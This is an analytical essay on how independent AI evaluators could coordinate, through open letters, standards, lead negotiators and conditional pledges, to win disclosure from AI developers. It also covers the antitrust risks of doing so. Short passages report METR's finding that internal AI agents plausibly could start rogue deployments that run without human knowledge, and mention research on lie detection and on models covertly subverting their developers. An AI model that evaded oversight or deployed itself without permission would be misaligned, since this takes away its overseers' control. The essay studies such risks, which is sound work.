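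Private access can also weaken the strongest member's interest in winning disclosure for everyone. Suppose that A, in the example above, can now read the logs privately and so values their publication at 20 instead of 60. The campaign is still worthwhile, because it costs 45 and the three evaluators together value publication at 60. But no evaluator would now pay for it alone, so A's private access has turned a privileged group into an intermediate one.

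## How organisation changes the chances of success

Olson expected that a group of intermediate size would need some coordination to get what it wants. Evaluators can coordinate loosely, by signing an open letter, or tightly, by binding themselves to hold out for disclosure. A common standard for evaluations and a lead evaluator that deals with several developers at once fall between the two. More commitment should put more pressure on a developer, but it is harder to obtain because evaluators are reluctant to commit before they know who else will.

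### A threshold model of joining

A developer can replace one uncooperative evaluator more easily than ten, so each evaluator's risk in holding out falls as others join. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled choices of this kind in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using the example of a riot, which becomes less risky to join as it grows. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks and that person joins. This threshold is different from the number of participants a joint demand needs to succeed.

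Suppose ten evaluators are deciding whether to hold out, and each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must hold out before they will. The thresholds run from 0 to 9. The evaluator with a threshold of 0 holds out whatever the others do, which is enough for the evaluator with a threshold of 1 to join, and so on until all ten hold out. If the second evaluator's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first would hold out, because nobody else would act with only one other.

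The average threshold rose only from 4.5 to 4.6, and nine of the ten evaluators are as willing as before. Someone who saw only the results would probably think the first group was committed and the second timid. A group of keener evaluators can do even worse. If all ten had a threshold of 1, each would hold out if just one other did, but nobody would go first, so nobody would hold out.

A failed campaign is weak evidence that evaluators don't care about disclosure. Organisers may gain more by persuading one hesitant evaluator who decides early whether to join than by raising enthusiasm across the field.

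Granovetter's model leaves out free-riding. It assumes that joining only becomes more attractive as more people join, but an evaluator may prefer to stay out once the others can succeed without it. The model also assumes that people can see how many others have joined, which evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements often can't.

### What an open letter adds

An open letter helps with the second problem by making public who supports a demand. Michael Chwe's *Rational Ritual* (2001) explains that people who will act only if others do need to know what the others want, and also that the others know it too. A private poll could tell evaluators how many of them support a demand, but a published list of names also shows them that the others know.

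Organisers can also collect signatures privately and publish them together, so that nobody has to be the first to sign publicly. This avoids the problem in the example based on Granovetter's model, where only one of the ten evaluators may sign because the others are each waiting for more people to go first.

The signatures on the September letter did not commit any organisation, so an evaluator deciding whether to turn down a contract can learn little from them about how many others would do the same. Organisers could find out more by asking each organisation, in confidence, how many others would have to refuse contracts before it would too.

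### AEF-1 as a common standard

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, the *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, with a checklist on 4 December 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) summarises its main requirements. Evaluators must at least be able to send the model any query, and ideally have access to its internal workings. They need enough computing power to test repeatedly and explore, and enough time to be thorough. They must also control the evaluation's scope and methods and how the results are presented.

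Other conditions concern independence. The developer must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and evaluators must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the standard also covers pay that depends on results and the recusal of people with conflicts. The checklist turns such conditions into factual questions, such as whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

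The September letter's signatories named three early adopters of AEF-1, all of them evaluators. Transluce used the standard when it evaluated how models behave in conversations about mental health, METR used it for its *Frontier Risk Report*, and SecureBio cited it in its principles. An evaluator that adopts AEF-1 agrees to document its working conditions, but the developer doesn't have to improve them.

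A standard can still help evaluators get better terms. It saves each of them drafting work and gives them an obvious minimum to insist on. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how people who want to coordinate but can't discuss every detail often settle on whichever option stands out, and a published minimum is likely to stand out to evaluators.

Developers may also prefer to settle terms early. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that agreeing access rights before a review makes the developer less likely to restrict access midway or stop evaluators from following up a worrying finding. The developer can also use the negotiation to specify the safeguards it needs. A detailed agreement doesn't prevent every such disagreement, though. Apollo's dispute with OpenAI in December 2026 was partly about how much of the agreed work the company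 would allow.

The checklist makes monitoring easier too. If evaluators attach it to every report, their peers can see which conditions each of them accepted, and are likely to ask why a report lacks one. But nobody is responsible for checking the answers. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, see an emerging consensus on the conditions evaluators need, and cite AEF-1 as evidence. They also find that the bodies that could accredit evaluators or settle disputes are only beginning to form, so independent evaluation still depends on the goodwill of a few companies.

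A minimum standard could also exclude some evaluators. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and could compare the work of an African evaluator with AEF-1 in eight of them. None of the eight documented all of AEF-1's minimum conditions, though they add that few academic evaluations anywhere would. Sunbird AI's work on speech recognition in Uganda and SAfriSenti, a South African project on analysing sentiment in text, came closest. Both were limited by funding rather than by the companies that supplied their tools.

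If evaluators refused all work below AEF-1, they would shut out groups that can't afford enough computing power, even where no developer was at fault. A joint demand would be fairer if it covered only what the developer controls, such as access and redaction. There is also a risk that developers will treat a published minimum as all they need to offer.

### One evaluator and four developers

The closest example of a lead evaluator dealing with several developers is METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. METR negotiated only for itself, but it used the same process with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time. It wanted to find out whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

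The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model at the time, including the raw chain of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make those deployments highly robust against attempts to stop them.

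METR first wrote a private report for each company and then the industry-wide report, which the companies could redact but not veto. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, as notice. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain reports for approval.

METR worked with all four companies at once, which probably made it easier for each to agree, since each could expect its rivals to accept similar exposure. METR also let companies anonymise their information, so a worrying detail didn't have to appear beside a company's name.

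METR accepted less accountability in return for this cooperation. Any company could have withdrawn without readers knowing. METR flagged redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, so it removed a number of interesting supporting details without marking where. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. It acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected both the design of the process and how hard it pushed back on redactions.

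These concessions weakened the pressure on companies to disclose. The public can't draw conclusions from a refusal it never hears about, or mark down a company whose results it can't tell apart from the others'. The four companies might have refused stricter terms, but METR did not test this. It tentatively plans a similar exercise in late 2026, when a refusal would be harder to hide because readers would notice if one of the original four were missing from the second report.

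If the lead also negotiated for the other evaluators, which did not happen in METR's exercise, the developer would face one negotiator and could not play one evaluator's offer off against another's. But the supporting evaluators would have to trust the lead, whose interests may differ from theirs. In October, according to Reuters, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions. The next day Anthropic announced employee-level access for METR, while SecureBio remained in the lowest tier.

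Government evaluators have also worked together under lead institutes. Adan and colleagues examined the three joint testing exercises that the international network of AI safety institutes published in 2024 and 2025. In all three, the institutes that led the exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya progressed from annotating answers in Kiswahili to designing new tests on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but no published record shows it running a model. The same is true of Canada, so national income can't fully explain which institutes ran the models.

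This division of work may have contributed to scoring errors. In the July 2025 exercise, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues can't show whether the division caused the errors, or whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles. Evaluators who support a lead could still protect themselves by agreeing beforehand who will see the evidence and who must approve a settlement with the developer.

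### Evidence from coordinated investors

The best evidence on lead members comes from shareholders. Investors who want a company to change its environmental or social practices often approach its managers together and, like evaluators, have to decide who will do the work. *Coordinated Engagements* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2026) studied such approaches made through the Principles for Responsible Investment, a large international network.

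The network acts as a neutral coordinator and provides expertise, rules and help with data. According to Altiorem's summary of the study, *Coordinated engagements*, it covered 31 projects, in which 224 investors approached 1,077 companies in 63 countries, making 1,654 engagements. Sixteen projects had a single tier of investors with equal roles. The other fifteen had two tiers, in which named lead investors conducted the dialogue and the rest supported them.

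On average, 52.7% of the engagements succeeded, against 2.8% in a comparison group. Coordination alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because investors choose which companies to approach and what to ask for. *Active Ownership* (2015), by the same three economists, provides a rough benchmark. It found that one large investor's engagements with American companies succeeded 18% of the time between 1999 and 2009. The two studies covered different companies, periods and goals, so the difference between 18% and 52.7% doesn't measure what coordination adds either.

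Comparing the two kinds of project is more informative, since both took place in the same network. Dimson and colleagues found that leadership was decisive and that the two-tier structure raised the rate of success. Slides by Dimson (2025), in *Coordinated Engagements*, report that companies had higher returns on assets and unusually high share returns after two-tier groups approached them, but showed no change after single-tier groups did. However, investors did not assign the structures at random, and may have been more willing to lead where they expected to succeed.

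The average two-tier investor group had 1.4 leads and 21 supporters, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Coordinated Engagements* (2021). Groups did better when the lead came from the target company's own country and when the supporters were influential, for instance because they jointly held more of the company's shares. Investors were more likely to lead if they had a larger stake in the company, were less busy leading other projects, and faced less free-riding in the group.

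Investors also attracted more money from clients after engagements that they had led or that had succeeded. Olson would call this a selective incentive, because the reward goes to those who did the work. Donors could create a similar incentive by giving more to evaluators that take the lead in negotiations.

By these findings, METR looks like a natural lead, since it has the most experience with developers and the most access to gain or lose. But it is also the busiest evaluator and is short of researchers. The Forum could do some of what the investors' network does, such as keeping records and organising supporters, so that METR would only need to supply a negotiator. For a particular developer, an evaluator that already knows the company's systems and staff might fill the role of the domestic lead.

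The success rates don't apply to evaluators. Shareholders own part of the company they try to influence, and they can vote against its directors or sell their shares. Evaluators have no such rights, and some get their information only under a contract with the developer. The investors also approached more than a thousand companies, whereas only a handful of developers build the most advanced AI. The study supports giving a small campaign a clear lead and influential backers, but it doesn't show how often such a campaign would succeed against an AI developer.

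### A pledge that binds only if enough sign

A binding pledge to hold out penalises evaluators who back out. No group of AI evaluators appears to have made one. A pledge can also solve the problem of going first if it takes effect only once a set number of evaluators (the trigger) have signed.

The ten evaluators whose cascade stopped at one, with personal thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, could all hold out under a pledge that takes effect only if all ten sign. If fewer sign, the pledge lapses and nobody has to refuse. If all ten sign, each has nine others refusing too, which is enough even for the most cautious. Signing is therefore safe for everyone, and all ten refuse.

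The trigger can be lower than ten. An evaluator will sign if the trigger guarantees enough other signatories to meet its threshold. A trigger of three guarantees each signatory two others, so the evaluators with thresholds of 0, 2 and 2 will sign.

| Trigger | Evaluators willing to sign | Does the pledge take effect? | Evaluators holding out in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | No | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 10 |
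| 5 | 5 | Yes | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | Yes | 10 |

Once three evaluators are holding out, the one with a threshold of 3 joins without a pledge, and the rest follow. A trigger of three therefore closes the gap that stopped the cascade. It also prevents any single evaluator from blocking the campaign, which a trigger of ten would allow. But the seven who join later have promised nothing and can leave whenever the developer makes them an attractive offer.

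A pledge's trigger must also be high enough to leave the developer short of evaluators. In the earlier example of twelve qualified evaluators and a developer that needs four, that takes nine holdouts. A pledge that took effect at three would expose three evaluators to retaliation without much chance of success unless others followed. Evaluators don't know one another's thresholds, so they would be safer with a trigger close to the number needed for success.

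Even a safe pledge can fail if evaluators expect it to, because an evaluator who thinks nobody else will sign gains nothing by signing. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998). Under these contracts, the organiser pays a small bonus to everyone who signed if the plan falls through. Suppose a donor offers each signatory $5,000 if fewer than ten evaluators sign. An evaluator who expects the pledge to fail now gains by signing. One who expects nine others to sign gains by becoming the tenth, as long as the demand is worth more to it than what it loses by holding out. If all ten follow this reasoning, the pledge succeeds and the donor pays nothing.

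People may also sign a pledge and then not act on it. Members of the Free State Project, a libertarian movement, pledged to move to New Hampshire within five years of the 20,000th signature. The project reached that number in 2016, but by 2022 only about 6,000 had moved. Nobody could enforce the pledge, and moving house is a large sacrifice. Evaluators would be fewer and better able to watch each other, but turning down OpenAI or Anthropic could also be a large sacrifice. To discourage members from breaking a pledge, they could pay deposits that they would lose if they broke it, or agree that the Forum would name anyone who did.

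The signatories would also have to decide which work to refuse. If they refused everything, there might be nobody to investigate the next incident like the one at Hugging Face, which could harm the public. If they exempted incident investigations, they would give up their leverage when a developer most needs outside credibility. One compromise would be to investigate any incident, provided they could say publicly what the developer had withheld.

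### Bak-Coleman's objection to the Forum

This assumes that evaluators deserve the trust they would rely on. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the Forum's members are too close to the AI industry to be called independent. Bak-Coleman traces many of the twelve member organisations to the same donors, especially charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Some of the billionaires behind those charities have also invested in AI companies.

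People move between these organisations too. METR's former chief operating officer, now on its board, was also a founding advisor at Transluce. The chief executive of Guidelight, another member, previously worked for OpenAI and for a philanthropic fund. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that assessed oil companies. METR's conflict-of-interest policy contains a suitable test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

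Bak-Coleman finds loopholes in AEF-1. The checklist's employment question covers only people who work for a developer or its competitor during the evaluation, so it misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. One member of METR's team for the November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR could accurately answer "No". By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

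AEF-1 bars a developer from controlling its own evaluator but doesn't expressly bar control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds. Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that it can't stop a developer from influencing an evaluator with the prospect of future access.

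METR's account of the *Frontier Risk Report* supports the last of these criticisms, since the wish to preserve relationships affected what METR published. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember behind the state's two new laws on auditors, raised a related problem when she told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators' contracts with the companies they evaluate can create a conflict of interest.

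Defenders of the Forum have a partial answer. Ties to donors show that evaluators could be biased, but evaluators have also reached conclusions that developers can't have welcomed, such as METR's judgement that Anthropic's public report understated how fast its research was accelerating. METR itself disclosed the job discussions that the checklist missed. The Forum could close several loopholes with short amendments, such as adding questions about the previous four years and about job offers.

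Disclosure is a better answer than either of these, because if a developer publishes its incident logs, readers can check an evaluator's conclusions and have less need to trust its donors. Bak-Coleman's criticism therefore counts much more against evaluators who seek private access than against those who demand publication. A developer could still use it to dismiss the Forum's demands, and twelve organisations with overlapping donors look less like twelve separate judgements. Shared donors may help the members coordinate, but a donor invested in AI companies might discourage them from holding out.

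### Whether a joint refusal would be legal

The other objection is that evaluators who agree to refuse work could break US competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, as illegal per se, so the parties can't defend them by pointing to good effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Nonprofits are not generally exempt, and the exemption for trade unions protects employees, not independent organisations that sell or offer a service.

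The most worrying precedent is *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). In 1983 about 100 private lawyers in Washington, DC, who regularly represented poor defendants for fees set by the city, refused to take new cases until the fees rose. The courts soon faced a crisis, and the city raised the fees. The lawyers argued that better pay would give defendants better representation. The Supreme Court assumed that it had, but still held that the boycott was illegal per se and that the First Amendment did not protect it.

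Eight years earlier, in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Court had protected the nonviolent parts of another boycott as political expression. Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, had refused to buy from white merchants in a campaign for racial equality, and a state court had held the organisers liable for more than $1 million. In the *Trial Lawyers* case, the Court distinguished the two boycotts because the residents had sought no special advantage for themselves in the market, whereas the lawyers wanted a higher price for their own services.

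Evaluators fall between the two cases. If they refused to work until developers published safety information, the benefit would go mainly to the public, and organisations such as METR and Transluce charge developers no fees, so they could not be conspiring to raise them. But unlike the shoppers in Mississippi, evaluators compete with one another to provide a service to the companies they would boycott. A developer could argue that better access is a form of payment. The September letter's demand for secure funding would also look more like the lawyers' demand if evaluators that charge fees refused to work until they got it.

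A court that denied evaluators the protection of *Claiborne* would not necessarily treat their agreement as illegal per se, since the agreement might have nothing to do with price. Other cases show that good intentions would be a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that public safety justified a ban on competitive bidding. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), it ruled against dentists who had agreed not to send X-rays to patients' insurers. Unlike the dentists, who withheld information that customers wanted, evaluators would be trying to get information released. They could argue under the rule of reason that disclosure helps customers choose between AI products and so improves competition.

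Coordinated investors have already faced competition claims. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shareholdings and climate commitments to reduce coal output. A federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed in 2025. Even an unsuccessful claim could ruin a small evaluator because competition cases are expensive to defend, and private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses.

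The legal risk increases as evaluators commit more firmly to acting together. Signing an open letter is mostly speech, and publishing a voluntary standard is usually lawful. Each evaluator can also decide independently to refuse work that falls short of AEF-1, and announce that decision. A conditional pledge carries the most risk because it is an explicit agreement to refuse work, and the promise that assures evaluators that others will refuse too would also be a plaintiff's best evidence. Even if nobody signed anything, exchanging information about who would refuse, and when, could help to prove an agreement.

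Evaluators could reduce their risk under competition law by keeping fees out of their demands, letting members leave freely and refusing only work that they could not report honestly. Before starting, they could use the Justice Department's business review procedure to ask whether it would challenge their plan, although a favourable reply would not stop a developer from suing. They can also ask legislators to require the same terms. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court has generally protected joint lobbying from competition law, even when the lobbyists would profit from the result.

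## Differing aims and costs, and which coalitions hold together

Evaluators differ in how many others they want alongside them before they hold out, and they are cautious for different reasons. They do different work, so they want different things disclosed. They also depend on developers to different degrees, so holding out would harm some far more than others. For example, one evaluator might want everything in a joint demand but depend too heavily on developers to hold out for it, while another could refuse a developer without much loss but care about only one clause.

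### What different audits need

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much three resources help auditors with different tasks. Access ranged from seeing only a model's final answer to seeing the activity of its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output. Data meant the number of queries or replies the auditor could collect from the model. Compute meant the size of the auditor's probe, a small neural network that learns to perform the audit from examples with known answers. They ran each combination 64 times.

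The probes performed three tasks. In the fairness audit, they estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. In manipulation detection, they predicted whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or had secretly substituted its response to a different input. In lie detection, they predicted whether a language model's reply was a lie.

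| Task | Models audited | Gain from more data | Gain from more compute | Gain from more access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness audit (average error) | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Manipulation detection (score) | 1,500 small classifiers | Little beyond about 100 queries per model | Little beyond the smallest probes | Score rises by about 0.19 in all |
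| Lie detection (score) | 4 large language models | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 | 0.13 from the layer nearest the output, 0.01 or less from each further layer |

The score is the chance that a probe rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.50 and perfect detection scores 1.

These results have fairly intuitive explanations. A fairness gap is the difference between two averages of a model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate it. A swapped response is designed to look plausible, and probes that saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.50 however many queries they made. A developer would find it harder to fake several layers of internal activity convincingly.

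Lie detection falls in between, because more data can partly make up for less access. Probes given 3,000 replies but no hidden layers scored 0.90 on average, while probes given 100 replies and one hidden layer scored 0.92. Probes given 3,000 replies and one hidden layer scored 0.98.

Auditors with these tasks would therefore rank demands differently. A fairness auditor would ask for more free queries and computing power, while an auditor who suspects a developer of doctoring responses would ask for internal access. Suppose both auditors and a lie-detection researcher jointly demand internal access, and the developer instead offers thirty times as many queries. The fairness auditor gets nearly everything it needs, the lie-detection researcher gets a good part, and the auditor looking for doctored responses gets almost nothing, so the offer may split the group even though it is the same for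 everyone.

The experiment supports this ranking only roughly. The classifiers were tiny, with five input features each, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that three tasks can't represent all audits. Other methods might do better with the same resources. Access may be less useful to a lie-detection researcher than the table suggests. Probes trained on models that had been told to lie scored 0.99 on lies of that type but only 0.67 on other types, and extra access sometimes made them worse. The experiment also left out logs, internal documents and staff interviews, which evaluators asked for repeatedly in 2026.

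Evaluators' own proposals in autumn 2026 show similar differences. Apollo Research wrote its principles for assessing one risk, that models will covertly subvert their developers, while METR wanted to examine misalignment more broadly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR as wanting access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, using the Hugging Face hack as its example. SecureBio, which lost one of its five days with Astra, would presumably value time highly.

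### What each evaluator could lose

A developer can punish an evaluator only by taking away something the developer controls. Adan and colleagues offer a way to work out what that is by separating authority over an evaluation's design (what to test and how) from authority over its infrastructure (the computing power, data, money and model access it runs on). They count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own while it lasts, because nobody can withdraw it at will, but free usage from a provider as only partly the evaluator's.

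In the study's twelve African projects and three international testing exercises, evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. One of the study's criteria for independence is whether an evaluator can run adversarial tests without endangering its access. Holding out requires something close to this, although the cases studied were collaborations, not refusals. The study also discusses the researcher Meredith Whittaker's argument that people who rely on industry's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid unwelcome findings even if nobody censors them.

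On this view, a university researcher who tests public models with grant money has little to lose from a developer's anger. METR controls its own funding but not its access. A firm that a developer pays could lose funding, access, and perhaps other business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic would fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, while the nonprofits it was discussing pilots with would use their own money.

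Evaluators that depend on a single developer have even more to lose by refusing it. Koivula and Tlaie warn that an assessor may come to rely on regular contracts from one AI company, and that staff who used to work for such a company may still own shares they can't yet sell. In October, companies and evaluators discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This could have a similar effect, because an evaluator with internal access at only one developer would lose all of that access by refusing the developer.

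Some of these costs, such as the hopes of future access that worry Bak-Coleman, are hard for other evaluators to see. Coalition members may therefore not know who is closest to leaving.

The evaluators who care most about a demand often risk the most by holding out for it. Those who study unreleased models or internal incidents would gain the most from better access, but they also have the most access to lose. Fairness auditors can do much of their work on public products, so they could refuse an embedded placement with little loss, but they would gain little from the access others were holding out for.

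### Stable coalitions

Economists who study cartels have a test for whether a group will hold together. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (1983), d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues analysed a market in which a cartel sets a high price and smaller firms outside it follow. Every firm in the industry benefits from the cartel, but the outsiders benefit disproportionately because they sell at the high price without restricting their output. A member is therefore tempted to leave if the cartel would survive its departure.

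A coalition is stable if no member would do better by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would do better by joining (external stability). *(Un)stable vertical collusive agreements*, which extends the idea to cartels of suppliers and their customers, stresses that firms must consider how their own move would change profits. Similarly, an evaluator thinking of leaving would need to ask whether the other members' demand for disclosure would still succeed.

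Suppose that five evaluators each value the success of a joint demand at 10, but holding out would cost them different amounts.

| Evaluator | Cost of holding out | Net gain if it holds out and the demand succeeds | Net gain if the demand succeeds without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| D | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| E | 12 | −2 | 10 |

If the demand needs three evaluators to succeed, any three of A, B, C and D form a stable coalition. The demand would fail if any member left, so that member would save at most 8 but lose 10. Outsiders get the benefit without joining, so they have no reason to join.

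A coalition of four would not be stable, because any member could leave and the other three would still succeed. E would never stay in a coalition without compensation, since its cost exceeds its benefit. But an outcome in which nobody holds out is also stable, as in Palfrey and Rosenthal's game.

Stability doesn't determine which three evaluators will hold out. A, B and C could do it at a total cost of 12, or B, C and D at a total cost of 18. Each of the four would rather be the one left out. D has the strongest reason to wait for the others, because being left out would save it 8, compared with 2 for A.

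If the demand needs four evaluators, only A, B, C and D can make it succeed, and D gains 2 by taking part. If D's cost were 11 instead of 8, it would leave and the demand would fail.

If the demand needs all five evaluators, E leaves, because it would lose 2 by staying. The campaign would still be worthwhile overall, since the five would gain 50 at a total cost of 32. The other four have a combined net gain of 20, so they can pay E the 2 it needs to break even. If they split this equally, each would pay 0.5, and even D would still come out ahead by 1.5.

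Arranging the payment could be difficult. E is now pivotal and could demand up to the full 20 that the others gain. It would join without any payment if holding out cost it only 9, but the others couldn't easily check its true cost. Paying an organisation to refuse a client could also be damaging evidence in a competition case, so the evaluators might prefer to ask a donor to replace E's lost income.

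D'Aspremont and colleagues showed that a stable cartel always exists among a finite number of firms with the same costs. Evaluators can't rely on this result, because their costs differ and a demand may need a minimum number of them. When all five evaluators must take part and nobody compensates E, the only stable outcome is that no one holds out for disclosure.

### How large a stable coalition can be

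Some demands have no sharp threshold, and each additional refusal might win a little more disclosure, much as each country that cuts its pollution makes the air a little cleaner. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, studied treaties on problems of this kind, which no outside authority can enforce. He proved mathematically Olson's conjecture that full cooperation can last only among a "small" group of countries. Depending on the problem, "small" can mean fewer than three countries or as many as 200.

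A simple calculation shows why the number varies. Suppose an evaluator that refuses loses 2.5, and each refusal is worth 1 to every evaluator in the field, including the one that refuses. Nobody would refuse alone, and two evaluators refusing together would each gain 2 and lose 2.5. Three would each gain 3 and come out 0.5 ahead. If one of the three left, the other two would stop refusing, so it has reason to stay. If a fourth joined, it would do better to leave again, because the other three would keep refusing without it. The stable size is therefore three.

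This is true whether the field has five evaluators or forty. In a field of forty, each evaluator would gain 37.5 if everybody refused. If only three refuse, those three gain 0.5 each and the other 37 gain 3 each without refusing. If each evaluator gave up 25.5 by refusing instead, the stable size would be 26, so most of the field would take part, but each member would still gain only 0.5. In this model, coalitions can be large only when members have little to gain beyond what they put in.

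Whether a few dozen evaluators are too many could therefore depend on the demand. The model also assumes that members notice when somebody leaves, but confidential contracts can hide a departure. Economists call such treaties "self-enforcing", but McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements*, point out that the term is misleading because it means that an agreement is stable, not that anything makes the members comply. A member could support the demand in public and still accept weaker terms in private.

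### When differences help

In the five-evaluator example, differences in cost help when a demand needs only some of the evaluators and hurt when it needs all of them. Suppose each evaluator had the average cost, 6.4. Three of them would then bear a total cost of 19.2 to win a demand that A, B and C can win at a total cost of 12. But if the demand needed all five, each would gain 3.6 and stay, whereas in the actual group E leaves.

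The sociologists Pamela Oliver, Gerald Marwell and Ruy Teixeira argued in *A Theory of the Critical Mass* (1985) that differences among members can also help a group get started. If early contributions achieve little and later ones achieve more, a group of identical people may never begin, because nobody wants to contribute first. A few members who care unusually strongly, or have unusual resources, may do so anyway, which makes contributing worthwhile for everyone else.

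Suppose that any evaluator loses 3 by refusing a developer, and that the first refusal is worth 1 to an ordinary evaluator, the second another 2, the third another 4 and the fourth another 5. An ordinary evaluator would make the third or fourth refusal but not the first or second, so in a group of ordinary evaluators nobody refuses. Suppose the group also includes one evaluator that values disclosure four times as much as an ordinary evaluator does, and another that values it twice as much. The first refusal is worth 4 to the keenest evaluator, so it refuses. The second is worth 4 to the next keenest, so it refuses too, and the ordinary evaluators then have reason to join.

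Holding out probably follows this pattern, since a developer can easily replace the first evaluators who refuse. Drafting a common standard is more like the opposite case, in which the first contribution produces most of the benefit. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira found that keen members who go first in such cases can reduce the total effort, because the others then have little reason to add anything. A group might get more from its less interested members by asking them to contribute early, while their help still makes a visible difference.

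Evaluators that are keen on disclosure can start a campaign only if they can bear the losses from refusing to work with the developer. Those that most want internal records usually also have the most access to lose. An evaluator that values disclosure four times as much as usual won't go first if it would also lose five times as much as usual by refusing. The best candidate to start a hold-out is therefore an evaluator that cares a great deal about disclosure but doesn't depend on the developer, such as a well-funded nonprofit that works mainly on public models.

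### Broad and narrow demands

Evaluators with different aims can either ask only for what they all want or combine everyone's priorities into one package. The danger of the first approach is that an agreement requiring everyone's consent can go only as far as the least enthusiastic party will accept. The political scientist Arild Underdal called this the "law of the least ambitious program" in 1980.

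The five evaluators could try to keep E by weakening the demand. Suppose a weaker demand would be worth only 6 to each of them but would annoy the developer less, so their costs would fall to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. All five would then gain by taking part, and their total net gain would be 15. Keeping the original demand and paying E to stay would give them a total of 18. Weakening the demand is therefore worse here, though it is easier to arrange because nobody has to raise money or judge whether E is exaggerating.

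A package has the opposite effect on membership. In the next example, holding out costs each of three evaluators 6, and the demand succeeds only if all three take part.

| Evaluator | Value of more queries and compute | Value of internal access | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness auditor | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Auditor looking for doctored responses | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Lie-detection researcher | 5 | 5 | 10 |

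A demand for queries and compute would attract only the fairness auditor, and one for internal access only the auditor looking for doctored responses, so neither could succeed. If the evaluators demand both, each of the three gains 4 and the coalition is stable.

But a developer can break up the package by granting part of it. If it provides the extra queries and compute, the fairness auditor already has 9 of the 10 it wanted and won't give up another 6 for the rest. The lie-detection researcher also leaves, because internal access is worth only 5 to it. Only the auditor looking for doctored responses remains, and the demand needs three evaluators. A developer will probably prefer to concede queries and compute, because they reveal much less than internal access does.

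Evaluators could agree in advance to treat a partial concession as a refusal, but members who had already got what they wanted would have little reason to keep that agreement. The coalition could also leave out of its joint request whatever the developer can most easily concede, and accept that some evaluators won't join. A package of demands asks for more disclosure in total, so the developer has more reason to resist.

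### The range of signatories to the September letter

People with very different aims signed the September letter. The AI Evaluator Forum's list of notable signatories includes Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, a group known for exposing bias in AI systems, and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency. It also includes the heads of companies that publish comparisons of AI models, a founder of a company working on AI insurance, and Mitch Prinstein, who co-directs a university centre on technology and brain development.

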